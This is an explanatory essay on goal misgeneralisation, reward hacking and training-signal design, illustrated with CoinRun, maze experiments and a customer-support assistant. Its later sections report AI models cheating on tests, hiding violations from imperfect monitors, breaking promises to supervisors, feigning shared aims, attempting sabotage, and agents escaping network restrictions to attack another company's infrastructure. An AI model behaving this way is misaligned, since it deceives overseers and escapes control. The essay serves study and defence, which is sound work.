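To tell goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, engineers can run the unwanted behaviour through the training grader. If the grader gives no point for a reset link sent in reply to a double charge, it is scoring correctly and the training cases were too narrow. If it gives a point, the reward is wrong. The cause isn't always clear, as with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to "be informative"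 from harmless questions, where that was appropriate. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such advice. One developer guessed that the raters had disagreed about whether to reward it, and the cause remained unresolved.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches the aim exactly, unlike the score in the boat race. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the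 agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned either to move right or to head for the wall. To test this, the researchers built a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached it, it went through and kept going right. The agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, instead gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

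Counting collected coins would have hidden much of this, because a coin in a random place often lies on the agent's path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate on a test like this means little without an estimate of how often a system with the wrong aim would succeed by accident.

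Sometimes there is no clear right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training left open whether colour or shape mattered, and a designer who hadn't thought about it couldn't say which choice was the mistake.

An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that simply fails. In one case Shah and colleagues describe, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner sometimes visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that used a wrong order. The agent kept following, incurring repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.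 When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did no particular harm.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" also describes a case without reinforcement learning, involving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which the model asked for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known, but the examples also fitted the rule "ask something first", and Gopher followed that rule.

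### Equal test scores, different models

Engineers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. This doesn't help here, because held-out data have the same gaps as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. When those models have learned different patterns, training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily.

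Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a *D* of 10 days and a β of 0.7 per day with a *D* of 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so data from the first weeks fit both equally well. But the standard formula for the share of the population ill at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln β*D*)/β*D*, gives 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. More data from the same weeks wouldn't show which forecast is right.

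D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

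Language models that score about the same on a standard test can also differ in what they have learned about people. The researchers fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 agreed with human ratings about equally well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking", and by how much, and repeated this for other jobs. The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

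This suggests training several copies of a model and looking for inputs on which they disagree. Pairs of the image classifiers disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images, but on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Disagreement also helps distinguish underspecification from a bias that every good model learns from the training data. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, any model that scores as well as possible will use the ink, so all the copies will share the fault.

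Agreement between copies is less informative than disagreement. The CoinRun agents consistently moved to the right across random seeds, even though pursuing the coin would have earned as much reward in training. When one aim is much easier to learn than the other, every copy may learn the easier one.

### Choosing levels by regret

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, and more randomisation helped further. But to make this change, someone had to know that the coin's position mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) looked for a training method that could find such levels itself.

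Training can fit both a true goal and a proxy goal, such as "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" for a mouse in a maze. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount *C*. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when the system is in use. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

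Suppose that 1 level in 1,000 separates the aims, and that success is worth 1.

| Aim | Return on the 999 ordinary levels | Return on the separating level | Average return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Reach the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |

Ordinary training is meant to raise the average, and the wrong aim lowers that average by only a thousandth of a point. If training draws levels in random batches of 250, almost four in five batches won't contain a separating level. Training also never reaches the exact optimum. The paper's first theorem shows that if training stops within some margin ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues only the proxy can be among the acceptable results. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, but if it does, the policy's return in use will be more than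 β*C* below the best possible. If every level in use separates the aims as sharply as the one in the table, the mouse that averaged 0.999 in training now scores 0.

Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets. In minimax regret training, an adversary repeatedly chooses the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse heads for the corner, an ideal adversary would choose the separating level every time, raising the loss from 0.001 to 1.

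The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in use is within ε of the best possible, however rare the separating levels were in training. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that the policy meets in use, so the regret there can't exceed the worst case. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each. The adversary selects levels for high regret rather than low return, because selecting for low return might lead it to mazes that nobody can solve. An unsolvable maze has a return of 0 but also a regret of 0, since no policy could do better.

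Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, with α ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second. The third kind rewarded the mouse for opening chests with keys. It usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but its separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

With random sampling, the mice pursued the wrong aim in the corner and chest mazes until about 10% of training levels separated the aims. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. Two regret-based methods did better in most cases. One replayed the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other also edited them slightly to create similar levels. In the corner maze, mice trained with any version of these methods learned the right aim at 1%. With the editing method, mice pursued the right aim in all three mazes even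 when only 1 in 100,000 levels separated the aims, provided that the method had the true best return for every level.

Outside small mazes, the highest possible return on a level is usually unknown, so the practical version estimated regret using the highest return any policy had achieved there. If the mouse has never earned more than 0.3 on a level where 1 is possible, and still earns 0.3, the estimated regret is zero and the mouse appears to have mastered the level. This happened in the chest maze, where high returns were unlikely to occur by chance on the separating levels. In that maze, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than random sampling.

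The replay method also has to find a separating level before it can replay one, so it fails when such levels are extremely rare or absent. Editing levels can overcome this, but only if the edits can turn an ordinary level into a separating one. The whole approach assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, which designers are least likely to have considered. An adversary that searches for unusual levels would also seek out those where the reward is wrong.

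The support company could use its own staff to estimate regret. If staff solved a billing complaint and the assistant did not, that ticket has high regret and should come up more often in training. This only works for tickets that the company already has or can invent realistically, and whose outcome it can judge.

### Correct examples and language models

A language-model experiment closely resembles CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. Every reward was right, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. On new questions with shuffled options, the training cut Llama 3.1-8B's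 accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised its share of A answers from 26% to 94%.

The models could still solve at least some of the problems they answered wrongly. According to an AI judge, a small Qwen model reached the correct solution in its reasoning but chose a wrong option in about 66% of cases. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put this at 19%. In one transcript, the model explicitly rejected option A in its reasoning and then chose it.

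The habit of choosing A also spread to other kinds of questions. Another Qwen model chose a harmful option over honest work in 84% of samples when the harmful option was A, and never when it was B. Although this was a single prompt, swapping the options shows that the model was following the letter and not the content. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered almost completely on maths. Others recovered only partly, and two runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects.

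The larger Qwen models kept solving the problems instead of taking the shortcut, though Mishra and colleagues found that size alone didn't determine which models took it. A CoinRun agent starts with no information about what a coin is for, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want when they ask a maths question. This may make the language model more likely to learn the intended task.

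Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which prior training has the opposite effect. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because rewarding correct answers had taught the model to act as Alice, who refuses B questions. The researchers had deliberately trained in those refusals, and they warn that natural failures may look different. But the experiment shows that training can improve performance on one set of questions while eliminating it on the same questions with a different label, without any loss of ability.

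A language model can also learn unintended lessons that no game agent could, because it has background knowledge to draw on. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give archaic names when asked for a bird species. The examples fitted both "use old bird names" and "write as if it were the nineteenth century", and the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in another.

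Some of these lessons are harmful. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on aesthetic preferences that were unpopular but not immoral. Its average score on four measures of bad behaviour, including willingness to frame a colleague, rose from 0.03 to 0.49. A second round of training on ordinary material, such as correct financial advice, lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08.

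What a model learns depends on its starting point as well as its training examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to snapshots of a model from different stages of its pretraining. Some snapshots became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Similarly, the image classifiers that differed only in their seeds learned different things from the same examples.

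The game results therefore carry over as an explanation of how training can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. Most of these experiments used small or older models, and a sensible developer wouldn't put every correct answer under A. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their own examples to fail. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) provides some evidence from less artificial settings. It found that models including GPT-4o associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, sometimes strongly enough to override the sentence's meaning.

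### Is this just badly chosen data?

A sceptic could object that all these failures come from poor training data, and that moving a few coins would fix them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) offers some support. It traces many surprising behaviours of language models to patterns that developers unintentionally included in the data, and concludes that such behaviours can in principle be fixed. The objection is sound as advice on repairs, since engineers who find this fault should change the training cases and leave the reward alone.

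But the objection holds only if developers can tell beforehand which cases are missing. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which learns to book restaurants for a user who always met her friends there. Its designers would have had to think of including a pandemic in the training, along with changes in countless other things that had never varied.

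An agent may learn the wrong aim even when its training data contain the information needed to learn the right one. In another of their experiments, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though training had rewarded it only for apples. Training in episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem, but few people would think of episode length as a kind of variety in training data.

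This is harder with large language models because developers combine training data from many sources, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* points out that developers may never audit the combined dataset. A set of polite refusals and a set of maths answers can each be fine on its own, but a difference in formatting between them can teach the model to refuse based on formatting.

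The support company can start by listing what never varied in its tickets. Perhaps every problem had the same solution, every customer wrote in English and nobody mentioned a lawyer. Each of these constants could let a second aim fit the training data, so the engineers can add tickets in which it doesn't hold. A 2% share of such examples worked in CoinRun, but the corner maze needed 10%, which suggests that no single share is right for every task. The engineers should therefore keep adding these tickets until results on them stop improving. They will still miss some constants. To catch those, they need to test the finished assistant on cases where the possible aims lead to different behavior, and have auditors search the training data for unintended lessons. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses language models as the auditors.

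## Choosing a training method that conveys the intended task

Even if the support company repairs its reward and widens its range of tickets, it still has to choose a training signal that conveys the rest of what the manager means. The engineers could show the assistant how good staff answer, ask people which of two answers they prefer, check automatically whether the problem is solved, grade answers against a list of criteria, or write down the company's principles and the reasons for them. Each method supplies different information about the task and leaves different gaps.

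### What each method conveys

A demonstration, such as a good support worker's transcript, contains every step the worker took but doesn't show which steps mattered. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds that whoever gives a demonstration has to know roughly how to do the task well, and that a system trained on demonstrations typically won't become much better than its teachers.

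A demonstration can also teach something nobody intended. Developers often train one model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the reasoning and answers of a teacher model that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. The copies learned to rationalise breaking a rule. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so checking every example for violations would have found nothing to remove.

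Comparisons suit tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. Leike and colleagues describe training with a reward model as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The manager can judge the outcome without knowing which of forty database searches led to it, and the training algorithm assigns credit to individual actions. The system can therefore find solutions that no rater would have thought of, much as the Go program AlphaGo changed the course of a game with a move that no human would have recommended.

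Judging an outcome isn't always easier than producing it. A rater who can't work out the answer to a yes-or-no question can't grade a model's answer to it either. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate. That looks less safe now that Wen and colleagues have shown how well a trained model can argue for a wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues describe several proposals for helping raters judge tasks that people can't judge unaided. Two systems could debate in front of a human judge, or an assistant trained on easier work could help people evaluate the next assistant. As of 2021, researchers had tried these ideas only in toy settings.

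A separate reward model also makes faults easier to locate. If the assistant sends dismissive replies, the engineers can score some of them with the reward model. High scores mean the reward model didn't learn the raters' judgments correctly or the raters were wrong. Low scores mean the assistant hasn't yet learned what the reward model rewards.

If a program can check the result, the company can use it instead of raters, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. For a forgotten password, the program could check whether the customer logged in afterwards. But passing that check doesn't indicate which methods the assistant was allowed to use. An assistant that got the customer in by switching off her account's security checks would get the same reward.

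A rubric breaks a judgement into criteria, each worth a certain number of points. For billing complaints, the company might give 4 points for finding the cause of the charge, 3 for explaining what happens next, 2 for a considerate tone and 1 for brevity. A short, polite reply that explains what happens next but never finds the cause scores 6, while a rude, rambling one that only finds the cause scores 4. The engineers can fix this by giving no points unless the reply finds the cause. The rubric still leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of, such as checking that the customer owns the account.

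Written principles can cover situations that nobody listed, as long as they include reasons. For example, "Don't issue refunds over £100" doesn't make clear what to do about three refunds of £90. Adding "because a person should check large payments" implies that a person should check these too, since they total £270.

| Method | What the system can learn from it | What it leaves open | Goals it suits | Fault it invites |
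|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | What a competent person or model did in particular cases | Which features mattered, and why | Tasks that someone can already do well | Copying the teacher's mistakes and habits |
| Human preferences, usually through a reward model | Which results people favour | What they would favour with more time or knowledge | Qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define | Convincing the raters instead of doing the task |
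| Automatically checked results | Whether the result passed | Acceptable ways of getting there, and anything the check omits | Code, mathematics and other work with a clear test | Passing the check without doing the task |
| Rubrics | Which features earn points, and how many | Requirements missing from the list | Long answers with several separate requirements | Collecting easy points while missing the main one |
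| Written principles with reasons | What to aim for and why | How the principles apply to a new case, and which one takes priority | Work too varied to cover with examples | Finding excuses for exceptions |

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

All five methods treat the training signal as a target to optimize. Some older research on robots instead treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is good evidence in those situations but may be useless in others.

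In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. Her reward doesn't mention lava because her training map has none. If the robot takes the reward literally, it will drive through lava when that is the shortest way. But if it knows she wrote the reward with that map in mind, it can infer that she might have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava.

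To make this precise, let *φ*(*ξ*) list the features of a route *ξ*, such as the number of grass squares, and let the weights *w* give the value of each feature, so that the route's total reward is *w*ᵀ*φ*(*ξ*). Alice's written reward has weights *w̃*, the true reward has weights *w*\*, and *M̃* is the training map. The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour on the training map:

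P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β · *w*\*ᵀ*φ̃*)

Here *φ̃* is the average list of features for the routes that *w̃* produces on that map, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some set of weights *w* is the true one:

P(*w*\* = *w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β · *w*ᵀ*φ̃*) / *Z̃*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward. *Z̃*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, so the formula depends on how good her choice was compared with the alternatives.

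Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one with a penalty for lava and one without, and she wrote the one without. The robot initially assigns a 10% probability to lava being harmful. A shortcut through lava is worth 2 more than the long way round if lava is harmless and 8 less if it is harmful. The parameter β is 1.

On a training map without lava, both rewards produce the same route, so Alice was equally likely to write either one, whatever she thought of lava. The robot's belief that lava is harmful therefore stays at 10%. If the training map had contained the shortcut, her reward would have sent the robot across it. She would have chosen this reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, if lava were harmless, and e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + 1), or 0.03%, if it were harmful. The robot's belief that lava is harmful would then drop from 10% to about 1 in 24,000. So with the same written reward,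 the robot has reason to be cautious about lava after training on the first map, but can be confident that lava is harmless after training on the second.

A robot that is unsure whether lava is harmful will still cross it if it maximizes average reward, because with a 10% chance of harm, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 more than the detour on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample plausible rewards and plan for the worst of them, which in this example means taking the detour.

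The experiments used small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using the method drove into lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot could treat it as uncertain.

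A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The method also works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers make random errors, not systematic ones. It wouldn't have helped the supervisor in the previous example who confused two switches, because her reward would have been bad on the training map too. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one true reward.

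Assistance games extend the idea from a single written reward to everything a person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one where a human and an assistant act to maximise the same reward. The assistant has to infer that reward from the human's behaviour, so asking a question can help it. Suppose the support assistant is 60% sure that the manager wants an immediate refund, a wrong guess lowers the reward by 10, and asking lowers it by 1. Refunding immediately would lower the reward by 4 on average, so the assistant should ask. At 95% certainty, the expected loss is only 0.5, so it should refund without asking. By contrast, training on the raters' 60% majority could make the assistant refund almost every time.

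Assistance games are hard to scale. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier ones had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters and took place in small grids, with goals such as collecting lemons. Ten parameters are too few to describe what a customer wants. But language models have already learned a lot about how people interpret incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

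### Training a model to reason from a specification

Developers can use this background knowledge by training a model on a written specification. In one version, they show the model the relevant principles, have it reason about them before answering, and train it on the good results with the principles removed. A grader that can see the specification then scores further attempts. The aim is for the model to work out what a principle implies in a new case, as the assistant would have to do with three refunds of £90.

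In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this kind of training on o3, a reasoning model. They taught it to reason from principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information relevant to the task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model expecting to be graded.

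OpenAI has since put more emphasis on reasons in its own specification. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. It argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions run out. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters.

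The examples in a specification need as much care as training tickets do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations lead to the same response. Such an example can't teach a model which consideration should win when they conflict. For the support company, an example with a loyal customer who has a good claim but no receipt would be more useful than one in which an angry customer with no receipt demands a second refund for something she never bought.

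A model may also stop following written principles if the reward favours something else. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied models that had a written constitution but whose training increasingly led them to break it. A second model read the constitution, the request and the reasoning, and scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on how motivated it was, meaning how far it defended a conclusion instead of looking for one. On every task, motivated reasoning increased as training progressed, and the models used it to justify behaviour that contradicted their constitution. A model that cites its principles fluently may therefore still be trying to justify breaking them.

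### Changing what a flawed reward teaches

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

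One explanation is that a model learns something about what sort of system it is when it cheats against instructions. Inoculation prompting is meant to change what the model learns by changing the instruction. During training, the engineers tell the assistant that the exercise is to close as many tickets as possible by any means. An assistant that closes unsolved tickets is then following instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. The engineers remove this instruction before the assistant starts serving real customers.

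*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared models that learned to hack their reward with models that never did. Misalignment rose around when hacking began, and didn't rise in the runs without hacking. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack.

The researchers also tried to get the same protection without a prompt. They trained a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief by every measure they used, and defended it in debates and under adversarial questioning. But the belief didn't prevent the wider misalignment that followed hacking. So persuading a model that an action is acceptable doesn't have the same effect as giving it permission when it acts.

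Inoculation doesn't fix the reward, and it may hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave a model with misalignment that appears only when something in its situation resembles its training. The support company should therefore test an inoculated assistant with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training instruction.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes planning for this kind of failure. If flawed rewards are likely to teach a bad motivation, developers could try to make it a fairly harmless one, such as a contained wish to score well, rather than something like a desire for power. This would be a fallback for faults that an audit has missed, and engineers who already know that the ticket counter is wrong should still fix it.

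### Models that aim to please the grader

Even a correct reward can teach a model to take its grader into account. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, for example if it has a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests but no idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave perfectly as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

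Their companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a training run of o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A single belief isn't enough to measure this tendency. If a model learns that graders like a certain programming style and starts using it, it may simply have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks with opposite contents. In one set, the grader prefers a feature *f*, such as a compact kind of loop, and another authority prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

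rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers *f*.

If one copy uses the compact loop 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that follows the other authority and zero for one that ignores both.

The researchers applied this to snapshots of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding evaluations tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as the user and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

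In a more worrying test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time after reading documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It was much more honest after reading that honesty would be rewarded, but that improvement might disappear when nobody is scoring.

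To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding feature, the average gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the hacking less thoroughly changed far less.

The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). Reinforcement learning for capabilities can evidently increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't in every model.

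If training produces a model that aims to please the grader, adding more varied training cases may not help. Placing a few coins at random stopped the CoinRun agent from always running right, because doing so then earned it less reward. But if a model aims to please the grader and correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it earns full reward in every new case too, so training has nothing to correct. Choosing cases by regret has the same limitation. This is a reason to measure during training whether the model aims to please the grader, and to be careful about relying on automatic checks for everything.

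### Why breaking a rule can pay

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that reward training can produce a system that understands a safety rule and breaks it anyway. The argument applies to agents that gain reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation.

Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time if it obeys a rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Success earns a reward of 1, each detected violation reduces the reward by 3, and the monitor detects a share *p* of violations. The average reward is then 0.5 for obeying the rule and 0.9 − 3*p* for breaking it, so breaking it yields a higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4/3, or about 13.3%.

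If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rule earns an average reward of only 0.3, and training favours obedience. But some violations are harder to spot, and training reinforces the ones that go unpunished. Once the agent has learned to get caught only 10% of the time, breaking the rule earns an average of 0.6. Further training then makes the agent less safe, even though the reward scheme is the same.

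Baum contrasts an agent that treats a safety rule as evidence about what people want, as the robot in inverse reward design treats its reward, with one that treats the rule as an obstacle to reward. Payoffs like these favour the second interpretation. They can also favour motivated reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning. When the thought "this case is an exception" tends to come before a rewarded violation, training strengthens both the thought and the violation. Separate alignment training may not undo this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

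*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents in realistic office work. In 99.1% of 1,016 violations, the agent had retrieved the text of the rule it broke. In the sample that the researchers examined closely, agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal. These results are consistent with Baum's argument, but they don't show that payoffs in training caused the behavior.

An incident in July 2026 shows how oversight can backfire. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden (2026) recount in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means. OpenAI's grader did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, but these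 agents expected it to be checked, so they kept attacking and looked for ways to defeat the check.

The best reply to Baum is that developers choose the payoffs. The economists Gans and Holden start from the standard theory of law enforcement, in which a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. There is a limit to how heavily people can be penalized, but a developer can set an AI system's penalty at any level. In the example above, a penalty of 30 instead of 3 would lower the threshold from 13.3% to 1.3%. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent, as long as the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come.

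If an agent can erase the evidence of cheating, larger penalties mainly encourage it to hide the cheating better. Hochberg (2026) analyzes this in *Fixed or just hidden?* for tasks that can't be solved honestly. Suppose a successful cheat earns a reward of 1, cheating takes effort worth 0.05, and hiding it takes another 0.1. A grader withdraws the reward when it detects cheating, and it catches 80% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating. On average, open cheating is then worth 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, hidden cheating is worth 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and giving up is worth 0, so the penalty has made hidden cheating the best choice.

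Hochberg's remedy is to give cheating no reward. Both kinds of cheating then take effort and earn nothing, so the agent does better by giving up. Rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that a task can't be done also helps, but on its own that reward would have to exceed 0.75 here, which might lead the agent to report difficult tasks as impossible.

Removing the reward for a violation requires a grader that can tell real success from fake success, and such a grader may not exist. Engineers can still make obeying the rule more rewarding by dropping or redesigning tasks that are nearly impossible within the rules. If obeying then succeeds 85% of the time instead of 50%, the agent gains from breaking the rule only when the chance of detection is below 1.7%. This seems a better use of effort than endlessly improving the monitor as the agent learns to evade it.

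Clear instructions can help as well. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of their attempts overall. After the researchers added one sentence saying which took priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 attempts, and in all but one they left the test failing and reported the conflict. These models could therefore still follow the specification once told that it mattered more than the score. This doesn't refute Baum's argument, which is about what training favours in the long run.

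### The order of choices

The support company can choose a training method separately for each kind of ticket. It can first ask whether a program can check the result. A program can do this for forgotten passwords, so the assistant should earn its point when the customer logs in and the account's security settings haven't changed.

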